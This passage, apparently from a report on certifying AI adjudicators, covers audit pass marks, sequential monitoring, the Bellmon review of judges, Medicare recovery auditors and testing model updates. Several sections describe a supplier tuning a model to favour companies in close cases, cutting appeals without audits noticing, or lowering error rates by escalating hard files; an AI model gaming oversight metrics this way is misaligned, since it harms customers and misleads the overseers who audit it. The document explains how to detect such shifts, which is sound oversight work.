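After measuring an adjudicator's errors, calibration and bias, an operator still has to decide how bad a result must be to justify action. An error rate of 7% could justify removing the adjudicator in one service and renewing its certification in another, depending on what the operator compares that rate with.

### What to compare an adjudicator with

The simplest pass mark is a fixed maximum error rate, such as 5%. Suppliers know it in advance, and it does not depend on how other adjudicators perform. But the same rate may be too lenient for disputes about late parcels, where the rules are clear, and unattainable for disputes on which experts disagree.

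Comparing the adjudicator with the people it replaces shows whether the parties are better off. The operator has to audit the human decisions in the same blind way, and should do it early, because after a few years there may be none left to audit. Human performance can also be a very low standard. If nearly half of the human decisions are flawed, as with US food assistance denials in 2023, an adjudicator that got 30% wrong might be an improvement, but that would hardly justify certifying it indefinitely.

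Comparing each adjudicator with the rest of the pool takes the least extra work, since the same reviewers have already audited all 40. If the reviewers are too strict, they are too strict with every adjudicator. But one adjudicator will always rank last, even in an excellent pool, and the comparison can't reveal a fault that all of them share.

The operator can also measure how often experts agree with one another. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI systems that report the news. Experts who rated the neutrality of answers had an agreement of 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team refined its AI judge until its agreement with the experts' labels stopped improving or was comparable to the experts' agreement with one another. In a dispute service, if two reviewers working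 separately disagree on 8% of files, an adjudicator that disagrees with a reviewer on 8% is doing as well as another reviewer would, and both would fail if the pass mark allowed only 5% disagreement.

These standards work better together. If human adjudicators get 12% of cases wrong and experts disagree on 4%, a fixed maximum error rate between those figures is attainable and would improve on human performance. Comparing each adjudicator with the pool can then show which ones to examine first.

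A pass mark works only if the definition of an error stays the same. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool, a supplier of AI tools for schools. One evaluator looked for shallow answers and flagged 54.71% of a benchmark. After the team reworded the evaluator's instructions and required five repeated judgments to agree, it flagged 0.12% of the same benchmark. The person who defines an error can therefore have more influence on the result than the person who sets the pass mark.

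### Ten errors in 100

Suppose the operator of the service with 40 adjudicators removes any that make ten or more errors in the yearly audit of 100 decisions. An adjudicator with a true error rate of 5% has a 2.8% chance of being removed by bad luck. If all 40 have that error rate, the rule removes about one sound adjudicator a year. It catches an adjudicator with a true error rate of 10% only 55% of the time.

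| Errors that trigger removal | Sound adjudicators removed per year, out of 40 | Chance of catching one with a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.1 | 79% |
| 10 or more | 1.1 | 55% |
| 12 or more | 0.2 | 30% |

Moving the mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the operator needs to audit more decisions to reduce both. With 400 decisions per adjudicator and a mark of 30 errors, it would remove about 2% of sound adjudicators and catch 96% of those with a 10% error rate, but reviewers would have to read 16,000 files a year instead of 4,000. If five adjudicators run the same version with the same settings, the operator can combine their samples and get 500 audited decisions without any extra reviewing.

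A ranking of the 40 adjudicators would be even less reliable than the removal rule, because those ranked best and worst could easily have the same true error rate. If all 40 had a true error rate of 5%, there would be a 68% chance that at least one made ten or more errors, and a 78% chance that at least one made no more than one error.

The figures in the table also hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. If the operator used the imperfect reviewers described earlier and counted their flags as errors, the ten-error rule would remove about six sound adjudicators a year instead of one.

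Small samples can also make an adjudicator look better than it is. Rohlfs and colleagues checked that their evaluators still caught severe failures, and every evaluator caught all of them. But one had only 12 test cases, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate was just 73.5%. For another, which caught 79 out of 79, it was 95.4%. After *n* correct answers and no errors, the lower end is 0.025^(1/*n*), so an adjudicator needs 72 flawless decisions to show that it is right at least 95% of the time. A dozen flawless decisions on a rare kind of dispute are too few to certify it for that kind.

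### What each mistake costs

An operator who knew how many adjudicators in the pool were poor could work out from each audit result how likely the audited adjudicator was to be one of them. Suppose 36 of the 40 adjudicators have an error rate of 5% and the other four have a rate of 10%.

| Errors in 100 decisions | Chance that the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|
| 8 | 16% |
| 9 | 29% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 11 | 65% |
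| 12 | 80% |
| 13 | 89% |

An adjudicator with exactly ten errors is slightly more likely to be sound than not. Let *p* be the chance that it is poor, *K* the loss from keeping a poor adjudicator for another year and *R* the loss from removing a sound one. Removal is worthwhile when *pK* > (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, when *p* > *R*/(*R* + *K*).

A poor adjudicator makes 50 more errors a year than a sound one. At $1,000 per error, keeping it for a year costs $50,000. If the rest of the pool can absorb a removed adjudicator's cases, the main cost of a wrongful removal may be the $10,000 needed to test a replacement. The operator should then remove an adjudicator when *p*, the probability that it is poor, exceeds 17%, and the pass mark is nine errors. If humans have to decide the 1,000 cases at $200 each, a wrongful removal costs $210,000, *p* must exceed 81%, and the mark rises to 13. If keeping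 a poor adjudicator costs the same as removing a sound one, the mark is 11.

The $10,000 leaves out the supplier's lost income, and an operator that ignores that loss will tend to remove adjudicators too readily. The $1,000 is also an average, and the harm to a patient wrongly denied an operation is far greater.

The right mark also depends on how rare poor adjudicators are. If a strict admission test has left only one poor adjudicator in the pool, the ten-error rule still removes about one sound adjudicator a year, and two out of three removals are mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem. Before they made the changes, only 24 of their evaluators' 4,002 flags on the benchmark were correct, because real failures were so rare.

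### Comparing adjudicators with different caseloads

Many services cannot rely on random assignment to even out caseloads, because some certificates cover only simple disputes. These services usually correct for this by calculating how many errors an average member of the pool would have made on the same cases.

Suppose the pool gets 10% of disputes over unclear contracts wrong and 2% of those over late deliveries. Reviewers audit 100 decisions by each of two adjudicators and find eight errors in each sample. The first sample has 80 contract disputes and 20 deliveries, so we would expect 8.4 errors (80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02), and the adjudicator is about average. The second has 20 contract disputes and 80 deliveries, so we would expect only 3.6. This adjudicator made more than twice that many, and an average one would have only about a 3% chance of making eight or more.

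The operator should adjust only for things the adjudicator cannot control. An adjudicator that escalates every difficult file leaves itself an easy caseload, so the operator should consider its escalation rate alongside its error rate. The operator also needs a fixed limit on the error rate to notice weaknesses that all the adjudicators share. If all 40 are bad at unclear contracts, for example, adjustment makes a 10% error rate on those contracts the expected result.

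A funnel plot makes such comparisons fair when sample sizes differ. It plots each adjudicator's error rate against the number of audited decisions, *n*. A horizontal line marks the expected rate *p*, and control limits lie two and three standard errors from it, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The limits narrow into a funnel as *n* grows. At an expected rate of 5%, the upper limits are 9.4% and 11.5% for 100 decisions, and 7.2% and 8.3% for 400. The inner limit for 100 decisions is equivalent to the ten-error rule. In a pool of 40 sound adjudicators, one would cross the outer limit for 100 decisions about once every six years.

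When every point on the plot shifts suddenly, the measurement has usually changed. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's evaluators, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the school tools were no worse. If an operator automatically removed adjudicators based on AI reviewers' scores, a similar upgrade might lead it to remove all of them within a day.

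### Monitoring without more false alarms

Operators will want to look at results as they arrive, but ordinary significance tests allow for only one look. If an operator tests the accumulating results ten times, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound adjudicator will fail at least one test nearly 20% of the time.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let an operator check results constantly. To distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one, the operator starts a score at 1, doubles it after each error (0.10/0.05), and multiplies it by 0.947 after each correct decision (0.90/0.95), so about 13 correct decisions offset one error. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the operator checks. An adjudicator with a 10% error rate would reach 100 after roughly 240 audited decisions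 on average. A single test of fixed size would need about 320 decisions to catch that adjudicator 90% of the time with the same risk of a false alarm.

A good record lowers this score, which delays the alarm if the adjudicator later gets worse. After 1,000 audited decisions at a 5% error rate, the score is so low that if the error rate then doubled, it would typically take another 1,000 or so audited decisions to set off the alarm. A method called CUSUM resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so it would typically detect the same change after about 200. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even for a sound adjudicator, but with a limit of 100 that would take several thousand audited decisions on average.

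At 100 audits a year, auditing 200 decisions still takes two years, and in that time the adjudicator would get about 200 of its 2,000 cases wrong. It makes sense to audit more of an adjudicator's decisions when its score starts to rise.

### The Bellmon review of judges

The US Social Security Administration tried something similar with people in the 1980s. Its administrative law judges hear appeals from people whom state agencies have refused disability benefits. A claimant who loses can appeal again, but nobody appeals when a judge wrongly allows a claim. In 1980, Congress ordered the agency to review more of the judges' decisions because it was concerned that they allowed many claims and that their allowance rates varied widely. The programme was named after Senator Bellmon.

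According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), the agency began in October 1981 to review every favourable decision by judges who allowed at least 70% of claims. There were 106 such judges, about 13% of the total. The agency started with them because a study had found that its Appeals Council, the final stage of review within the agency, would have changed more of the favourable decisions by judges with high allowance rates.

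The agency then sorted the judges into four groups by how often the Appeals Council corrected them, and reviewed 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of their favourable decisions, depending on the group. To leave the programme, a judge at first had to keep the correction rate at 5% for three months in a row. The agency soon replaced this fixed mark with a relative one, roughly the rate in a national random sample. A memorandum warned of "other steps" if a judge did not improve. The judges understood this as a threat of disciplinary charges that could lead to dismissal.

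The judges' association sued. One judge testified to practising "defensive adjudication", and the court thought it reasonable for judges to read the programme as a message to decide close cases against claimants. It found no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but concluded as a matter of common sense that the pressure may have changed some outcomes, especially where disability depended on subjective factors. The court also said the agency's focus on allowance rates had "violated the spirit" of the law protecting the judges' independence. It still dismissed the case, because the agency had by then replaced the individual reviews with random samples.

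The agency measured its success by the gap in correction rates between the targeted judges and the random sample, and this gap narrowed over time. Decisions may have improved, as the agency concluded, but the gap would also have narrowed if judges had started to refuse doubtful claims, or if some of those selected for a high correction rate had just been unlucky at first.

The Appeals Council's decisions were also a questionable standard for judging the judges. In fiscal year 1985, the agency reviewed 6,000 randomly selected favourable decisions and let 91% stand. According to GAO's *Social Security*, a 1989 report by the audit office of Congress, federal courts upheld only 12 of the 136 Appeals Council reversals that claimants took to court. Claimants presumably chose their strongest cases, so the council was probably wrong less often than those figures suggest, but a judge it reversed might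 well have been right. The programme may have put pressure on the reviewers too. In *Wc v. R Bowen*, the Ninth Circuit added to its 1987 opinion that the programme's effect on the Appeals Council's impartiality weighed against reinstating the council's decisions.

A later case, *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), drew a clearer line between acceptable and unacceptable targets. Simon Nash, a judge in Buffalo, objected to peer review, to production goals such as 26 decisions every four weeks, and to the agency's attention to allowance rates. The Second Circuit accepted the peer review because it did not interfere with pending cases, and the goals because they were reasonable and did not dictate what a judge decided. The court said that coercing judges to decide more cases against claimants would be "a clear infringement of decisional independence", but the trial court had found no direct pressure to meet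 a fixed percentage. The agency could therefore treat unusual allowance rates as a sign of a possible problem, but could not make judges aim for a particular rate.

Federal law now bars agencies from rating the job performance of administrative law judges or giving them bonuses. ACUS goes further and advises agencies not to use quality reviews in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters.

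### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare has tried the opposite policy, in which pay depends directly on the metrics. Its recovery audit contractors are private companies that search paid claims for improper payments and keep a percentage of what they recover. Hospitals and doctors can appeal. *RAC program improvements*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the complaint that contractors faced no penalty when reviewers overturned many of their decisions.

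The agency responded with two limits from May 2015, described in CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017). A contractor must have less than 10% of its decisions overturned at the first level of appeal, and at least 95% of its decisions must be accurate. The first limit excludes claims that the provider corrected during the appeal and denials for missing or insufficient documents. These exclusions are reasonable, since new evidence can change the right answer, but they also give a contractor a reason to classify a doubtful denial as a paperwork problem.

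The published accuracy scores and appeal results still did not match after the limits were introduced. HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018) reports that the overturn rate for hospital claims rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, though some of those appeals may have concerned decisions made before the limits. CMS's *Appendices* to its report for fiscal year 2022 give accuracy scores of 96.79% to 98.91% for the five regions. Of the 57,466 claims decided at the first level of appeal that year, providers won 42% at least in part (21,547 fully and 2,722 partly).

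Selection explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Contractors lost $115.7 million at the first level of appeal, equal to a quarter of the overpayments they collected that year. If only 2% or 3% of their decisions were wrong, appeals should not have overturned so much, even allowing for delays between collection and appeal. The accuracy audits and the appeals probably measured different things, perhaps because appeal reviewers saw new documents or read the rules more generously. A contractor could comfortably pass the audit while losing a large share of its appeals.

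The newer contract in CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) turns the limits into thresholds for bonuses. An independent company audits each contractor's accuracy every month. Each percentage point above 95% adds 0.2 percentage points to the contractor's fee, so a 15% fee becomes 15.2% at 96% accuracy. Each point above 90% in the share of decisions upheld at the first appeal adds 0.1 points. The contractor must repay its fee if it loses at any level of appeal.

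Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. At a 15% fee, a contractor earns $150 for denying a $1,000 claim. Even with a 60% chance of eventually losing and repaying the fee, it earns $60 on average, before the cost of making and defending the denial. A contractor has a strong reason to avoid wrong decisions only if they cost it more than the fee it earned.

### Whether a machine needs independence

Critics of targets have a strong case. A judge whose career depends on meeting a target will be tempted to decide close cases in whatever way helps to meet it. Each decision will look defensible by itself, so neither an appeal nor an audit will expose the pressure. The harm falls on people whose claims are hardest to document, such as those in chronic pain. The official who sets the target may also benefit from it. The performance plan for the head of the Bellmon programme listed lower allowance rates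 among its goals, although the official testified that the real aim was better decisions. And if the reviewers misunderstand the law, a judge who applies it correctly will get a bad score. More accurate statistics would not give claimants what they are entitled to, which is a judge who thinks only about the claim.

Little of this applies directly to a model. It has no salary or pension, and a frozen version that never sees its scores will decide cases the same way however close it is to removal.

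The supplier, however, has income to protect, and can train the next version to do better on whatever the operator measures. In one respect this is more dangerous than pressure on judges, because judges can resist. The head of the Bellmon programme believed that its judges would resist any pressure. The court thought this might be "an undue compliment", but the judges were able to resist, and they went to court. If a supplier successfully tunes a model to favour one side in close cases, the model will favour that side in every close case.

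Suppose an adjudicator decides 1,000 cases a year, of which 100 are close, and it decides half of the close cases for companies and half for customers. If companies appeal 10% of their losses in these cases and customers appeal 2%, there will be six appeals. If the supplier then tunes the model to favour the company in every close case, there will be only two. The appeal rate improves, and the audit shows no change if reviewers consider either outcome acceptable in close cases. But if cases are assigned to adjudicators at random, companies will win five percentage points more often with this adjudicator than with the others. That is about three times the standard error for 1,000 cases, so an operator that looks for such shifts could detect it.

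A supplier could also lower the appeal rate by making the written reasons more persuasive, or lower the error rate by escalating more cases. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test sets secret so that suppliers cannot tune their models to them, and update about a third of the questions as the subject changes.

A supplier that tunes its model to make fewer errors in blind audits is doing what the operator wants, provided that the reviewers are right. Pressure to improve a metric is objectionable in itself when applied to judges, but for models it is objectionable only when the metric is bad. Operators should therefore attach consequences to audited errors and use appeal rates and win rates only to decide where to audit.

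The original objection still applies in full to human arbitrators who sign AI drafts. If an institution withdraws certificates from arbitrators who change too few drafts, some arbitrators will change sound drafts to keep their certificates.

### From warning to removal

The operator can act on weaker evidence if it has milder responses than removal. Under the 2025 Medicare contract, CMS can withdraw approval for a single type of review, cut the number of records a contractor may request, demand a corrective plan, narrow the contract or end it. A dispute service could use a similar range of responses.

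| Response | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 or more errors in the yearly 100 | Audit of 300 new decisions; supplier learns where the errors were |
| Narrower scope | Errors concentrated in one kind of dispute | No more cases of that kind, or a lower money limit |
| Suspension | 22 or more errors in the new 300, or strong evidence of bias | No new cases during an investigation |
| Removal | Investigation confirms a serious fault that the supplier cannot fix | Operator withdraws the certificate |

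About 13% of sound adjudicators would get a warning each year, so a warning should carry no penalty and probably no publicity. Only about 5% of those warned would fail the second audit. Across the pool, the operator would wrongly suspend a sound adjudicator for errors about once in four years, and would catch about 76% of adjudicators with a 10% error rate. With four such adjudicators in the pool, the two audits take about 6,300 reviews a year, far fewer than the 16,000 needed to audit 400 decisions from every adjudicator. The operator must not count the first 100 decisions in the second audit, because it chose the adjudicator for doing badly on them.

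A warning can also solve the problem. According to Glaze and colleagues, Social Security's appeals office found that nearly all its judges' errors were inadvertent, and it responded with training and clearer rules. If a supplier is warned that its model misreads delivery deadlines, it may be able to fix the error quickly, although the fix creates a new version of the model.

Operators often have to narrow an adjudicator's scope on little evidence. If reviewers find three errors in 12 disputes over faulty goods, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 57%. Sending those disputes to another adjudicator for a few months does little harm, so the operator can reasonably do it without waiting for more data. Removing the adjudicator altogether on the same evidence would be hard to justify.

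The operator also needs a way to suspend an adjudicator immediately, without a warning, if someone has tampered with it or it starts inventing evidence. Suspending one of 40 adjudicators is easy. But if ten of them run on the same faulty model, suspending them all removes a quarter of the service's capacity at once, and an operator with no human adjudicators in reserve will be tempted to keep using them.

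## When a changed model needs a new certificate

When a supplier fixes a fault that an audit exposed, the audit results no longer describe the adjudicator in use, because the fix may have introduced new errors. An AI adjudicator has many parts, some of which change daily, so it would be impractical for an operator to require a new certificate after every change.

### What can change

The most obvious part of an AI adjudicator is its weights, the model's learned parameters. An adjudicator also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every case), the documents it retrieves, tools such as a calculator or a legal database, and inference settings such as the amount of randomness. Changing any of these can alter outcomes even if the weights stay the same. The rules, the mix of disputes and the supplier's owner can change too.

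| What changes | Can the operator test the effect on old cases? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, system prompt, tools or inference settings | Yes | Compare the old and new versions before use |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, but they may change daily | Approve routine additions in advance and test regularly |
| Rules | Only after experts decide the old cases under the new rules | New certificate for the affected rules |
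| Mix of cases | Not if the old cases lack the new kind of dispute | Audit the new kind separately |
| Supplier's owner | No, because the outputs stay the same | Check for conflicts of interest |

Changes to the documents an adjudicator retrieves are easy to overlook. In *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*, adjudicators search a database of past decisions and favor recent ones. As the database grows, an adjudicator with the same model weights may decide the same claim differently in June than in January. Some of the precedents may be its own decisions, which could entrench an early mistake. In the design sketch, people review precedent-setting decisions, which should help.

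A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI to estimate surgical risk and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second uses the first one's estimates to set its alarm thresholds. An update improves those estimates for elderly patients, but the monitoring may get worse because its supplier tested it with the old estimates. A dispute service has the same problem if one model summarises the evidence and another decides the case, so the certificate should cover both.

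### Hashes, pinned versions and retirement

A hash shows that something has changed, but not how much. Removing a comma from the system prompt changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole prompt. An operator should hash the weights, settings, prompt, tools and document collection separately to see which part changed.

An operator that rents a model usually has to rely on the supplier's version names. The supplier promises that a pinned name, which often includes a date, will keep referring to one unchanged model. A general name may refer to a newer model next month. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as adjudicators in a wargame, using undated names for both. Some runs took place six weeks after the others, and Epstein could not rule out that the models had changed in between.

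To check for silent changes, the operator can run the same 100 old cases every week. If the model normally changes 3% of its outcomes from one run to the next, ten or more changed outcomes would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 runs.

Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the version available. Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a certified version. In the design sketch's example timetable, the respondent has 14 days to answer a claim, the loser has 30 days to appeal, and the appeal may take another 60. That is 104 days, not counting time for evidence. Some cases would outlast the version assigned to them, and a reviewer could no longer rerun that version to check a decision.

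The operator should negotiate a longer period in the contract, or have an outside certifier keep a working copy. It should also save several runs of the certified version on its test cases, because it will need them to evaluate the replacement. An operator that holds the weights can keep them instead.

### What the law treats as a new system

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows with the July amendments marked, defines this as a change that meets two conditions:

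- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance. The Act exempts changes in a system that keeps learning after release, if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

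A supplier can therefore avoid reassessments by listing a wide range of foreseen changes in the initial assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice for suppliers. This is a particular weakness for AI adjudicators because no independent body has to approve the list.

It is also unclear how much an adjudicator's outcomes must change before its compliance is affected. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. CERRE suggests asking whether accuracy, bias or robustness has changed significantly, possibly with numerical thresholds. Its hard cases include a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and a company that uses the vendor's own settings screen to adjust how a system scores job applicants.

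Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider. A pool operator that rewrites the system prompt of a supplier's adjudicator could therefore become responsible for the new conformity assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submits a plan with three parts:

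- the changes it intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- what effects they are likely to have

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for changing a device along with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Some modifications still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

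Somebody other than the supplier examines the plan, which is the important difference from the AI Act's treatment of adjudicators. A pool operator could examine plans too. It might let a supplier add new court rulings to the document collection and correct how the model reads dates, as long as each update passed an agreed test. It should reject a plan that only promises to "improve accuracy", because nobody could tell which changes that covers.

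A change control plan is less suitable for replacing the underlying model. A supplier that rents its model from an AI company may not know how the next version will differ, so it cannot describe the change in advance. The operator can still agree on the test in advance, but must then rely entirely on it.

According to CERRE, EU product guidance lets a provider skip tests of anything a modification did not affect. That makes sense for a machine with a new motor and an unchanged casing. But giving a language model a new instruction about delivery dates might also change how it interprets contracts, so an operator has to test widely to find out what the change did not affect.

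### Running the old version against the new

The simplest test of an update is to run both versions on the same closed cases and find those where the winner changes. If the two versions decide in the same way, any changes are due to chance and equally likely to favour either side. An exact sign test then gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

In the Kleros experiment, ten of the 11 changes between versions of Claude favoured the company and one favoured the customer. If each change were independently as likely to favour either side, all 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of directions would be equally likely. At least ten changes favour the company in 12 of these combinations (11 with exactly ten and one with all 11), and another 12 are as uneven in the customer's favour. The two-sided probability is 24/2,048, or about 0.012.

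The test needs at least six changed outcomes to find a significant shift at the usual 5% level, because even five out of five in the same direction has a probability of 0.0625. Suppose an update changes 4% of outcomes and three-quarters of those changes favour companies, so customers win two fewer cases per 100. With 1,000 old cases, the operator would see about 40 changes and detect the shift about nine times in ten. With 100 cases, it would usually see too few changes to detect the shift.

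The choice of old cases can bias the comparison. The old version decided nearly all appealed cases for the company, so if the operator uses those cases, almost every change from the recorded decision will favour the customer, even if the new version is identical to the old one. The operator should pick unpublished closed cases at random and run the old version on them again.

An uneven split does not prove that an update is bad. If the old version wrongly favoured customers, a good update would move outcomes towards companies. Human reviewers can settle this by reading the changed cases without knowing which version reached which outcome. They can skip the other cases because both versions found for the same party, so they were both right or both wrong. If reviewers prefer the new version in 28 of 40 changed cases and the old version in 12, the new version makes 16 fewer errors per 1,000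 cases. If the two versions were equally accurate, a sign test puts the probability of preferences at least this lopsided at about 0.017.

### Why each version must also be run against itself

An update can change many outcomes without favouring either side, as Epstein's wargame study shows. The study used 378 scripted actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator set a target, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one example, an action with stated odds of 60% succeeded on a roll of 10 under the published rules but failed on the same roll when Gemini set the target.

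A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so an operator that compared only the totals would have missed nearly all of these changes. A sign test would not have flagged them either, because a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 has a probability of about 0.27 when changes in either direction are equally likely.

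The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed comparing models' answers to individual questions, or their overall capability profiles, to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as new. For adjudicators, the individual answers are more important, because a modification can turn a party's win into a loss even if the model's average performance stays the same.

The operator therefore has to count all the changes, but some of them would have happened without an update. Epstein measured such changes by rerunning the same models on the same actions and rolls.

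| Outcomes changed | Model adjusts the rulebook's target | Model sets the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Two models that decided in exactly the same way would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself when rerun, so the 17.5% in the last row overstates the difference between the two companies' models. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves a difference of only about three percentage points in each column. Nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference, and Epstein reran Opus 5 with different surrounding software from that used in the comparison with Gemini.

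The reason for subtracting the average is simple algebra. Suppose the old version finds for the customer in a particular case with probability *p*, and the new version with probability *q*. Then:

- two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- two runs of the new version disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one run of each disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

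Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)². An excess of three percentage points could mean that 3% of cases now reliably go the other way, or that the customer's chances have shifted by about 17 percentage points in every case (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Running each version several more times would show which has happened.

Changes due to chance go in both directions equally often, so Claude's ten-to-one split is informative even without reruns. The total of 11 changes in 99 cases is harder to interpret because reruns of a single version might have produced nearly as many.

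Clear rules also make updates easier to test. Both models contradicted themselves much less often when they started from the rulebook's target, so a real change would be easier to notice. But the wargame had no correct outcomes, so Epstein could measure only how much the rulings changed.

### How much testing an update deserves

If every update needs a full new certificate, improvements will reach the parties late or not at all. Suppose an adjudicator decides 1,000 cases a year, and a new version would cut its error rate from 5% to 4%, preventing ten errors a year. If a full admission test costs $10,000 and the next update arrives three months later, the operator would be paying that much to prevent two or three errors, and most operators would skip the update.

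Freezing a version also gives people longer to learn its weaknesses. The design sketch recommends periodic updates partly because parties may probe a model for patterns they can exploit. A company with hundreds of disputes a year could learn which phrases tend to win, giving it an advantage over a customer with only one dispute.

If an update is approved without a test, the certificate no longer shows how accurate the model is. If an update doubled the error rate from 5% to 10%, the yearly audit with its ten-error rule would miss the increase almost half the time. Ten adjudicators running on the same model would then make 500 extra errors a year.

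The sensible compromise is to test every update cheaply and require a new certificate only for some. Running each version twice on 1,000 short files would cost about $400 at the bottom of the design sketch's price range. If 40 of the 1,000 outcomes change, the error rate on these files cannot have risen by more than four percentage points.

An updated model could keep its certificate if it changed only a few more outcomes than rerunning the old version would and did not clearly favour one side. Otherwise, human reviewers would read the changed cases, at a cost of perhaps $8,000 for 40 files. The operator would need a new certificate if the reviewers found the new version worse, or if they could not tell whether it was worse and the shift was large.

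With 40 adjudicators and four updates a year for each, the operator would run 160 sign tests a year. At a 5% significance level, up to about eight harmless updates would fail by chance. A failed test should therefore lead to a review of the changed cases, not automatic rejection.

Small shifts can also add up. Suppose each update changes 40 outcomes out of 1,000, with 25 favouring companies and 15 favouring customers. If updates favoured neither side, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so each update would pass when compared with the one before. After six such updates, customers would win six fewer cases per 100. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the certified version as well as with its immediate predecessor. This is another reason to save the certified version's results before the supplier retires it.

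### Drift and expiry dates

An adjudicator's error rate can rise even if nobody changes the adjudicator, because the mix of cases can change. Suppose an adjudicator gets 10% of disputes over unclear contracts wrong and 2% of disputes over late deliveries. If contract disputes make up a tenth of its cases and delivery disputes the rest, its overall error rate is 2.8%. If the share of contract disputes grows to half, the rate rises to 6%.

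The design sketch calls for monitoring shifts in outcomes, stated confidence and processing time, any of which may be an early sign of such drift. The weekly run of 100 old cases helps explain these shifts. If the adjudicator still decides the old cases as before but customers start winning less often in new ones, the likely cause is a change in the disputes or the evidence. If its decisions on the old cases have changed too, the operator should look for a change in the model, its settings or its documents.

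A fixed expiry date catches problems that this monitoring misses, because an adjudicator must pass again to stay in the pool even if nobody has found a reason to remove it. The renewal test must use recent disputes, because an unchanged model would probably get the same score on the original test.

Under the AI Act, certificates for systems in listed high-risk areas last at most four years, and the certifier can extend them after a reassessment. This limit applies only to certificates from independent bodies, so it does not cover self-assessed AI adjudicators. Four years would also be a long time for a dispute service whose disputes and rules may change every few months.

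The annual renewal in the design sketch suits an adjudicator that decides 1,000 cases a year better than one that decides only 20. Twenty cases provide little new evidence, so renewal would depend mostly on test cases. A service with 40 adjudicators should also spread the expiry dates over the year so that its reviewers don't have to examine all 40 at once.

### Which version decides a pending case

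Under the design sketch, each pending dispute keeps the same version of the adjudicator and the substantive rules that were in force when the dispute began. Procedural rules, such as the format for submitting evidence, may change midway if the change does not harm either party's case.

Fixing the version prevents people from influencing a result through timing. Otherwise, a company that knew an update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was coming could delay its reply until after the switch if the new version was more likely to favour it. A supplier or operator with an interest in a large case could also choose when to switch.

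The drawback is that both versions have to run side by side. An adjudicator that decides 1,000 cases a year and takes 60 days to decide each one has about 160 pending at any time. If updates arrive monthly, three versions may be in use at once. The old certificate should therefore let a version finish its assigned cases after it stops taking new ones.

The rule needs an exception for serious faults. If an update corrects a version that misreads delivery deadlines, an operator that kept using the old version for pending delivery disputes would knowingly produce wrong decisions. The operator should move all affected cases at once, before running either version on them, and tell the parties why. If it switched versions case by case after seeing the likely results, it would be deciding who wins. The cases could go to the corrected version once it has passed its test, or to a human if a party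 objects. The same procedure would work when a supplier retires a version early.

Appeals raise a related problem when a reviewer sends a case back for reconsideration. A frozen version given the same file and random seed would repeat its decision, so the reviewer has to add instructions or new evidence, or send the case to someone else.

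## Notice, reply and the effect of removal

When an operator removes an adjudicator, the supplier loses income and may lose customers elsewhere. People with pending cases may have to wait for a replacement. People whose cases the adjudicator has already decided may ask whether those decisions still count, and the winners will not want them reopened.

Most removal rules protect only the party losing the certificate. In the service with 40 adjudicators, that party is the supplier, which may have less at stake than a single customer. An adjudicator that decides 1,000 cases a year at $10 each brings in $10,000, and a customer can lose that much from one wrong decision.

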